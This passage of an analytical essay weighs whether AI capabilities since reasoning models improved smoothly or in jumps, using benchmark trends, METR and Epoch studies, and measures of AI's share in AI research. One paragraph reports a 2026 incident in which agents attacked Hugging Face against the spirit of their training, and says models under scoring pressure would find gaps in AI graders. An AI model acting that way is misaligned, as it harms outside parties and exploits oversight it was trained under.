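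Pachocki concedes that current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. OpenAI's use of its own models in September 2026 offers some support for this. Fortune (2026) reports that people at the company still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning made up only a minimal share of the work researchers handed to AI. This evidence is limited because a company might keep such decisions for people even if its models were good at them.

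Research judgement may therefore improve mainly as a by-product of training on maths and code, much as the human ability to do nuclear physics was a by-product of selection for other things. Ngo's objection would then apply again, because a model could get steadily better at checkable problems for years while its judgement barely improved, and then cross some threshold at which the skills combine.

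Experiments on transfer partly support this. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training reversed the direction of the change in its coverage of a set of programming contests. Developers evidently cannot count on a skill improving because a related one did. However, these were mid-sized models with narrow training, and frontier developers use a far wider mix of tasks.

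Results from chess are a smaller reason for caution about long projects. In work by Shen and colleagues, RL taught models to consider more and better moves but hardly to look further ahead, and they still struggled with lines of more than five moves.

Developers can also have another AI model grade work that no simple program can check, and use the grade as the reward. Pachocki describes this as a core part of how companies train assistants to behave well. He says it is effective on average but brittle, and that it depends on how many situations the training covers. He cites the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people but still did other things that went against the spirit of their training. A grader of research ideas would probably have similar gaps, and a model under strong pressure to score well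 would tend to find them.

The larger difference from evolution is that developers know about the problem. Pachocki writes that OpenAI spends a lot of time working out how abilities generalise and which skills to prioritise. He also says the company could make its models better at mathematics research specifically, but puts AI research and alignment first. Knowingly postponing an ability leaves a small improvement that the developer can make whenever its priorities change, though a competitor that cares more about mathematics can make it sooner.

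It also isn't clear that by-products have to arrive in leaps. If judgement depends on many small skills that each improve gradually, it may improve gradually too, only later. The human case shows that an ability can surge without being selected for, but not how often this happens.

### Label

RL on reasoning gets the label "like ordinary technology", though with less confidence than the label for concentration. The procedure resembles natural selection, but it lacks the feature that could have caused the human leap, which is selection for a target regardless of its usefulness. Training rewards working code, for example, which customers also buy. On work that can be checked, the returns have been smooth enough to forecast.

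The evidence for the label "like evolution" is much weaker for research judgement and loosely specified work. Developers mostly reward what they can check, and abilities elsewhere follow unevenly, as the label requires. But the label also requires those abilities to advance in irregular steps, which no experiment here has shown. The speed and jump scores for this criterion depend on the measured trends around the arrival of reasoning models.

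## Whether capability jumped after reasoning models arrived

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. If pretraining had left models with a lot of unused reasoning ability that reinforcement learning (RL) could bring out, broad measures of capability should have risen sharply over the next few months. Progress sped up at about that time, but it is harder to tell whether capability also jumped, because a sudden jump and a faster steady rise look similar when only a handful of models set a record each year.

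### Telling a step from a steeper slope

Suppose a score has been rising by *b* points a year until something changes at time *t*₀. A simple description of the score from then on is:

score = *a* + *b* × *t* + *J* + *c* × (*t* − *t*₀)

Here *a* is the starting level, *b* is the earlier gain per year, *J* is the size of the jump in points, and *c* is the extra gain per year afterwards. The jump equals *J*/*b* years of earlier progress, whatever the value of *c*. With *b* = 8, *J* = 4 and *c* = 6, it equals six months of progress. After a year the score has risen by 18 points instead of 8, and someone who compares only the first and last scores of that year could mistake all ten extra points for a jump.

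Tests can also create apparent jumps in capability, most obviously when their tasks change. When METR (2026) moved its time-horizon measure to a new task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied growth from tenfold to seventeenfold a year. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so joining the two series would show a burst of progress that came partly from the change in tasks.

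A single benchmark measures ability poorly, even if nobody changes it. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Scores typically barely move at first, then climb steeply, then flatten near the top, even if ability rises steadily.

Pass-or-fail scoring exaggerates this effect. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a model fails unless it gets every one right. A model that makes an error on 10% of steps passes 0.5% of such tasks. If its error rate halves to 5%, it passes 8%, and two further halvings take it to 28% and then 53%. The pass rate seems to jump even though the error rate falls at a steady pace. Work that passes may still not be usable. METR's *Notes* report that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark.

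### The bend in Epoch's index

Epoch AI fitted two joined straight lines to the record-setting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using models released up to December 2025. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before the bend and 15.5 points a year after it, about 1.9 times as fast. The 90% interval for that ratio is 1.3 to 3.1, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for how much. Epoch's best estimate for the date of the bend is 8 April 2024, and the interval for the date ends on 19 August 2024, a few weeks before OpenAI released o1-preview.

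The early date suggests that RL on reasoning cannot explain the whole acceleration, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Epoch required the two lines to meet, which rules out a sudden jump in September 2024 (*J* = 0). If there was a jump, the fitted line has to start climbing earlier to account for it. A later Epoch AI analysis, with data to 1 September 2026, fits separate lines to reasoning models, which gained 14 points a year, and to other models, which gained 6. Extended backwards, the two lines meet in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model came out.

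The models without long reasoning are better evidence. Their best score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. It then rose by 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5, including 3.5 points before July 2024. Something other than RL on reasoning was evidently speeding up the field by then, although developers may have trained some of the later models on the output of reasoning models.

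The step itself was small. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024, and o1-preview scored 135.8 in September. At 8.3 points a year, that 5.8-point gain equals about eight months of progress. Subtracting the twelve weeks between the releases leaves a step of five and a half months. Using o1-mini's slightly higher score instead gives about seven months, as does the gap between Epoch's two trend lines on the release date. Given the uncertainty in o1-preview's score, the step could be anywhere from almost zero to eleven months, far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

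Treating o1-preview and the full o1, released that December, as a single event gives a larger step. The best score rose 12.7 points in the six months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1, which put o1 about a year ahead of the old trend. But that rise also includes three months on the steeper slope, so it overstates *J*.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a sudden jump in capabilities. It compared eight curves, from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, by fitting each to earlier data and checking how well it predicted the next six months. On three of four measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so the exact shape remains uncertain.

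The fourth measure, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. This benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent RL training has not focused on such restricted conditions, but Epoch also has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a break reliably. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and maths, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they tested different kinds of work.

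Even for these measures, RL may not be the only cause of what happened after September 2024. Epoch points out that developers began using much more computing power per answer in the same few months, and the data cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

### METR's time horizon

On METR's January 2026 task set, the time horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At these rates, it grows to about 4, 7 and 17 times its length in a year. The new estimate of the doubling time falls within the confidence interval of the estimate from the old task set. METR warns that this interval describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, but the old and new sets share many tasks.

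Epoch also finds that growth in METR's series sped up by 40% in October 2024. The series had no visible jump at o1-preview. On the older task set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 18.7 minutes, and o1-preview, released nearly three months later, had one of 22.2 minutes. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, a gain of that size takes less than two months.

The later estimates in the series are much less reliable. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so there was little evidence of where its ability ended. In its progress report for February 2026, METR called the task set nearly saturated.

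*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The new doubling time is about 110 days, longer than January's 89, but this does not mean that progress has slowed, because METR changed the tasks again and added much longer ones.

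### Whether the boost from RL is fading

The forum essay *METR Time Horizons* argues that the faster pace is temporary, because developers can multiply RL with little extra computing power only while it is a small share of training. Using ten times as much RL raises the total computing power by 9% if RL starts at 1% of it, but multiplies the total by five and a half if RL starts at half.

The essay predicted that progress would begin to slow in 2026 and return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027, but that the gains would remain. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven, models' horizons are about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been, which puts them about two years ahead of the old trend.

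The ECI shows no such slowdown in the first half of 2026. The best score rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. No model set a record for nearly three months after that, and the best summer releases fell below the trend line. But in September, Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 167, slightly above the 165.3 its trend predicted for that date. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months is also still well below the earlier seven months.

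The best evidence that the speedup faded comes from a stricter version of the time horizon, which requires success on 80% of tasks. One reader of the essay thought this horizon had returned to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. Todd found Claude Opus 4.6 on trend or slightly below it at 80%, but slightly above trend at 50%. Slower progress in reliability would be a limitation for anyone who cannot easily check the work, but the evidence covers few models.

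RL could also be contributing less while something else, such as larger models, makes up for it. Todd notes that Claude Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it is about five times as large. The 2026 data are evidence against the predicted timing of the slowdown, but they don't show whether growth in RL caused the acceleration of 2024 and 2025.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out their reasoning. GPT-5.5 was right about half the time on questions that take people roughly three minutes. Measured this way, the time horizon of frontier models has doubled only about once a year since 2019, so written reasoning seems to account for much of the recent gain. However, the comparison with METR's results does not isolate the effect of RL, because the tasks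 differ and models could write out their reasoning before RL trained them to do it well.

### ARC-AGI-3

The largest rise on any prominent benchmark in 2026 came on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out the rules and goal of a game it has never seen, without instructions. People solve essentially all of the games. ARC Prize, which runs the test, scored the best model at 0.5% at the launch in March, Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% in early September.

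GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% in a separate run. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that this run let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, while the standard test deletes it after every move. The change in setup alone raised the model's score by 37 points, more than its 32-point lead over Claude Opus 5 on the standard test.

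Nobody can convert the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% into years, because the benchmark had no earlier trend. Models also started near zero, and scores that low are a very poor measure of how far models are from succeeding. In the 50-step example above, halving the error rate three times raises the success rate from 0.5% to 53%. What ARC-AGI-3 measured improved fast, but ECI, a broad measure, shows no comparable leap. GPT-6 Astra's ECI score was less than two points above trend, or about six weeks of progress.

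### Mythos Preview and software vulnerabilities

Claude Mythos Preview had a more obvious practical effect. Anthropic said in its announcement that engineers with no formal security training had asked the model to find serious vulnerabilities overnight and had woken up to a complete, working exploit. Yet an outside estimate placed the model roughly on the ECI trend, so any jump was mostly in cyber and related programming skills.

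METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for effects of this kind in public records of discoveries in software security, mathematics and optimisation. It checked whether the slope of the trends changed around January 2026. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, so METR expects that some mistakes remain.

The sharpest change was in security. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by 5 August. METR could confirm that AI discovered 18 of those 39. The data-transfer tool cURL disclosed 9 in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. Microsoft was on course to disclose about two and a half times its 2025 total, although only 1.3% of its entries credited AI.

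The figures exaggerate the change in capability. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of Mythos credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and people who spend more on searching will find more. Serious vulnerabilities generally increased less than minor ones. The number that attackers are known to have exploited rose only 10% in the first half of 2026, while disclosures rose 45%. However, attackers can exploit a vulnerability months or years after it is disclosed.

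Later models scored higher on cyber benchmarks. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* gives OpenAI's own results for GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The score on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit vulnerabilities, rose from 78.5% to 100%. On SRE-Bench, which tests the ability to take compiled programs apart, the share solved on the first attempt rose from 55.9% to 88.0%. Even with four attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 68.7%. These are large gains for two months, but ExploitBench cannot measure how far GPT-6 Astra's ability exceeds what is needed for a perfect score.

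### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

AI systems produced several major mathematical results that autumn, and mathematicians have checked some much more thoroughly than others. The table draws on Bauschard's roundup in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (2026) and on news reports about the two most famous problems.

| Result | Announced | Status by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
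| Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow | September, by OpenAI | Appears correct, but mathematicians have not fully vetted it |
| Matrix multiplication exponent of at most 9/4 | October, by OpenAI | Independent mathematicians have reportedly written up and extended the argument |
| Six papers by Google's Cogentic system | Autumn, by Google | No outside expert has checked them |
| Riemann hypothesis, on the distribution of prime numbers | 20 November, by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude | Two expert groups have certified a computer-checked proof |

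The Riemann proof has the strongest verification. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software checks every step. The remaining risk with such a proof is that its formal statement might differ from the real problem, but two independent tools confirmed that this one matched the standard version. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative certified the result the next day. Their certificate covers the classical hypothesis but not the broader one that Alpöge also claims.

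Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that MIT's Andrew Sutherland verified the proof on his own computer and had seen at least three other verifications. No human fully understands the proof yet. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of seven problems, including this one and Navier–Stokes, but has not decided whether to pay.

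Mathematicians had officially solved one of those problems in the 25 years since the institute set them. One success is too few to define a trend, so it is hard to tell whether two AI-assisted solutions in about ten weeks are the enormous jump they appear to be. Solving a famous problem is also an all-or-nothing test, since an almost complete proof counts as no proof.

Navier–Stokes may have been nearly within reach. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI started work on it after hearing that rivals were close, and used 10,000 AI agents. One rival, Tristan Buckmaster, said that OpenAI had taken the same approach as he and Alpöge, who were themselves using AI tools. The Riemann proof is harder to explain this way. In Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*, the specialist Brian Conrey said he had not expected the proof and doubted that any human was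 about to find it. Anthropic had said in August that it did not expect the methods behind Claude's partial result to lead to a proof.

The matrix multiplication result is the only one that fits AI Impacts' method. The exponent describes how fast the work of multiplying two matrices grows with their size, and lower is better. METR's August study found no acceleration in it. Six improvements between 2010 and 2024 lowered the record from 2.3737 to 2.3713. OpenAI's proof would lower it to 2.25, which equals about 700 years of progress at the rate of those fourteen years, or about 15 years at the average rate since 1969, when the record was 2.8074. Either figure would pass the ten-year threshold if the proof holds. The size of the jump depends on which period sets the past rate, a problem AI Impacts also had with the *Great Eastern*.

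This is probably a real jump in mathematics, but it is much weaker evidence of a jump in AI, because even a gradually improving system will produce nothing on a hard problem until it becomes able to solve it. The exponent also describes matrices of unlimited size, so lowering the bound on it does not make AI chips any faster.

A jump in mathematical ability itself would count against Christiano's argument, which predicts smooth progress on what developers train for. Epoch's index of maths benchmarks rose faster once reasoning models arrived, but its data end before these proofs.

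### Optimisation and work without a checker

Progress on ordinary optimisation problems changed much less. METR examined seven long-running records and found no clear acceleration in any. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no recent change in that rate. In a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, five entries attributed to AI accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. METR found this puzzling, since a language model had cheaply set new records on several optimisation problems in January. METR suggests that AI companies may be keeping such discoveries private.

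Models' performance has not jumped on work that no program can check, either. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. These tests show a persistent gap, but there are no earlier results to compare them with, so they cannot show whether judgement is improving smoothly or in steps.

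### Scores

RL on reasoning scores +1 for speed. Progress on the ECI nearly doubled in pace in 2024, but part of the acceleration began before reasoning models arrived, and part of the rest came from using more computing power per answer. Reasoning models improved by 14 points a year, 2.3 times the rate of other models since GPT-4, which would justify +2. But that is only about 1.3 times the rate of those other models in the year from February 2024.

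The score for jumps is 0. A positive score would require the label "like evolution", which the training evidence did not support, and the step at o1-preview was worth well under a year of progress. Counting o1-preview and o1 as one event would raise the step to about a year, but developers were still rewarding work that customers wanted, so the condition that keeps progress smooth still held. A negative score would favour the gradualists too much, because reasoning models did bring a small step, and nobody has shown that unchecked work is improving as fast as maths and code.

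## How much AI contributes to AI research

Reinforcement learning and extra computing power explain part of the faster progress since 2024. Another possible cause is that AI systems now help build their successors. Published figures on how much they help vary widely. In autumn 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research according to the company's own index, Anthropic employees said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times as productive, and outside evaluators estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. These figures measure different things, so all three can be true.

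### Five measures that are easily confused

- The *share of code written* by AI is the fraction of a company's new code that comes from a model.
- The *share of research led* by AI is the fraction of research work in which a model takes the lead and people supervise it.
- *Individual productivity* is how much a researcher gets done with AI, compared with the same person without it.
- A developer's *rate of progress* is how fast its models improve.
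- *Research without human direction* is work in which AI chooses the question, runs the experiments and judges the results.

The score for this criterion depends on how much AI has raised the rate of progress. That increase could easily be much smaller than the gains on the other measures. Suppose AI makes a company's researchers four times as productive, but they still share the same chips for experiments. If research depends equally on labour and experiments, it speeds up by a factor of √4, or 2. Suppose also that half of the company's past progress came from research and half from training models with more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, total progress becomes 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 = 1.5 times as fast. These weights are invented, and nobody knows the real ones well.

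### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on the rate of progress is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held around 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

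METR's factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) compares the rate at which the scores of Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 with their earlier rate, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes this as Anthropic making about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the two years before.

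The estimate depends on METR's choices more than the interval shows. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave factors from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, which would make its recent progress look too fast by comparison, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

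Anthropic may also have been catching up. Suppose a developer starts the year four months behind the leader, and both have been gaining 15 points a year. If it draws level by the end of the year, it has gained 20 points, so its progress has sped up by a factor of 1.33 even though the frontier has not sped up. Anthropic did close a gap of roughly this kind. It took 182 days to pass OpenAI's GPT-5 but only 84 to match GPT-5.4 Pro. The best ECI score from any company rose at almost the same rate from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as it had before GPT-5. METR's data run four months longer and include unreleased models, so the two records may still prove consistent, but there is little reason in the public record to apply the 1.9 figure to the whole industry.

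METR's overall judgement spans a wider range than its statistical estimate. Most of the staff who worked on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. This range also reflects evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR is even less sure how far the acceleration extends to broad or loosely specified work.

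The result surprised METR. Its staff had expected diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power to make a marked acceleration difficult without a remarkable increase in something else. thezvi adds that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's conclusion deserves some extra credence because it went against its staff's expectations, though thezvi thinks they should have expected it, since Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had reported a factor of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier.

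### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic still trains each generation with more computing power than the last, which improves its models, but that growth did not speed up, so it can't explain why progress did. The remaining possible causes are AI assistance, extra staff, more computing power for experiments, and good ideas that people would have had anyway.

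METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls that figure very uncertain. A factor of 1.9 means an additional 0.9 years of progress per year, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would make Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation turns the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 into 1.4 to 2.4, without allowing for any error in the 80%.

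The timing makes it harder to attribute the acceleration to AI. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic said in spring 2026 that the gains it could identify behind its Mythos model came from human research, and that the AI systems available at the time had not helped significantly. Human ideas therefore seem to have started the acceleration, and AI seems to have kept it going. This is possible because a good idea can give a one-time boost that fades while AI becomes more useful, and The Indian Express reports that AI's contribution grew over the period. But the index scores alone cannot show whether this happened, because a company that made one discovery after another would produce the same steep rise.

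METR says its estimate may be too high if METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI, if the index overstates progress by focusing on tasks that are easy to check, or if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It says the estimate may also be too low because some growth rates had recently risen further, AI is taking over more research tasks, and the index has sometimes understated how much a new model changes in practice.

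The focus on tasks that are easy to check seems the most serious of these concerns. RL on reasoning improves performance on these tasks in particular, so an index built from them could rise quickly while a model's research judgement barely changes. But much of the programming that AI research requires is also easy to check, so progress on such tasks is still real.

### Criticism and Anthropic's reply

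The usual criticism is that outsiders cannot check the conclusion. Brinsa complains that the public got "the verdict without the evidence", and METR accepts that people have to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. thezvi instead thinks the full case is stronger and that Anthropic allowed METR to make only part of it publicly. That may be true, but METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it. The redacted evidence therefore should not change an outsider's view much in either direction.

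Anthropic did not dispute METR's main findings. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though exactly how much was hard to say. In his statement in ETV Bharat, he said Anthropic's promised report was due in the following weeks and would cover where the company stands against its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. That policy sets out the safety measures Anthropic takes as its models become more capable.

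METR has already raised doubts about that last point. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, went further and read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". An admission by Anthropic would be fairly strong evidence, since a company preparing to sell shares has little reason to volunteer that it has crossed one of its own warning thresholds. A denial would be weaker evidence unless Anthropic released the data with it.

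### What developers report about themselves

In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This is a large change in how people work, but the share of code is a poor measure of how much AI contributes to research. AI can write all of the code whether a researcher dictates every design decision or types one vague sentence. The share also cannot rise by more than 20 percentage points, even if Claude becomes ten times as useful.

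Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures AI's contribution to AI research more directly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading, and those ratings could plausibly be biased toward Claude or toward whoever wrote the most text.

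Even if the 26% figure is correct, it would not account for a doubling. If Claude did 26% of the work with no human time, the staff could spend all their hours on the remaining 74% and finish 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times, as much in total. They could gain more if Claude also helped them with that 74%, which is consistent with Anthropic's staff telling METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and much less by working independently. The index was still below 1% four months after the acceleration began, so research led by Claude cannot have caused the first part of the acceleration.

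OpenAI made a comparable claim in *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September. By its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the work, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that they had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The system therefore saves researchers a good deal of work but often needs help to finish a day's task.

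OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version defines High as an effect equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. That definition is about individual productivity. If experiments are waiting for chips, such assistants might barely change the company's rate of progress.

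The two leading developers agree that AI now does a substantial amount of their research and that people still direct it. Each company chose its own measure and assessed itself, so the figures are better evidence that AI's contribution is growing than of how large it is.

### From eight times the code to twice the research

Anthropic also reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. This does not mean that research output rose eightfold, since coding is only part of the job. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, estimates the effect on research by applying standard economic models of how workers divide their time, assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025 (Kwa 2026). All the models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa presents this as his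 own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

A simple example shows why code output is evidence about research. Suppose a researcher spent half of each week coding and half on other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results, and every project needed the two in fixed proportions. If coding then took no time, the researcher could spend the whole week on the other work and finish twice as many projects. Each project would need as much code as before, so code output could at most double. An eightfold rise therefore rules out fixed proportions. Researchers must be getting some benefit from using extra code in place of other work, for instance by running five experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

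A common model that allows this kind of substitution is

research output = (code)^*s* × (other work)^(1 − *s*)

where *s* is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. In this model it pays to keep dividing time in the same way, so other work stays constant and output rises by the increase in code to the power *s*. With *s* = 1/2, eight times the code gives √8, or 2.8 times the research. The table shows how quickly the answer changes if coding was a smaller part of the job, or if the extra code is worth less than it seems.

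| Share of time once spent on coding | Code worth 8 times as much | Code worth 4 times as much | Code worth twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| One third | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| One quarter | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

A factor above two is possible only if coding filled more than a third of the week. Even if coding filled half the week, the new code would have to be worth more than four times as much as the old. Commenters on Kwa's post question both assumptions. One points out that his limit for fixed proportions depends on other work having taken half the time. Another objection, based on product development, is that when code is easier to produce, people test more ideas but find good ones about as often as before, so most of the extra code would go into ideas that fail.

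Anthropic's August 2025 survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers gives this objection some support. HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari* reports that 27% of their Claude-assisted work was on tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. Some of those tasks may have been valuable but too laborious without Claude. On average, though, work that people skip when short of time is probably worth less than the work they choose to do.

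Kwa's inference is useful because it starts from something Anthropic can count. The inference makes it hard to argue that researchers' output barely rose, but it does not establish a doubling. Under the invented weights used earlier, even 2.8 times the output per researcher would make the company's total progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

### Trials and surveys of productivity

People are bad at judging how much AI helps them, and counting code avoids having to ask them. The best evidence for this is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5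 or 3.7 Sonnet.

AI increased the time the developers took by 19%. They had predicted that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed that it had cut their time by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted larger savings than the developers had.

The slowdown is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026, and it may not have been quite accurate even for its own time. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant explains that he avoided submitting tasks that would have been daunting without AI, because METR might have assigned them to the no-AI group. He also left out large open-ended tasks, where he thought AI might have helped more. In mid-2025 he already found newer models much better, and he warned that it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

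METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. Newly recruited developers were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR considered these figures unreliable and probably too low, because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The participant's complaint about the first trial had become a serious problem for the method, because a randomised trial needs people who are willing to work without AI, and the people who gain most from AI are the least willing.

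A test of AI agents working alone suggests one reason early tools saved so little time. METR (2025) gave an agent a small set of tasks from the first trial. The agent's code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed a manual review, so a developer would have needed time to repair it.

Survey respondents report larger gains than the trials measured. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. METR expected speed to rise more than value. Someone who makes charts ten times as fast, for example, will make more charts, but the additional ones matter less. METR also gives tentative reasons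 to think the answers are too high.

The polls at Anthropic gave far higher numbers. Users of its most capable internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive, about double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae notes that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered informal Slack polls with little effort and individual gains don't produce equal gains for the company. METR had similarly criticized the sample size, coarse questions and framing of a more formal survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers. Employees may also be comparing how long their current tasks take with how long they would take by hand, including many tasks that nobody would do by hand.

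These individual gains provide a rough check on METR's estimate for the company. If AI alone makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, the invented weights imply that its researchers are about six times as productive. A twofold productivity gain, like the one in METR's survey, would make total progress only 1.2 times as fast, and a twelvefold gain would make it 2.2 times as fast. METR's estimate therefore fits best if Anthropic's researchers gain much more from AI than most people do, though less than they say. That is believable, since they use unreleased models and can run them with few limits. But their gain could be less than sixfold if research labour matters more to progress than the weights imply, or if AI causes less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

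### Research without human direction

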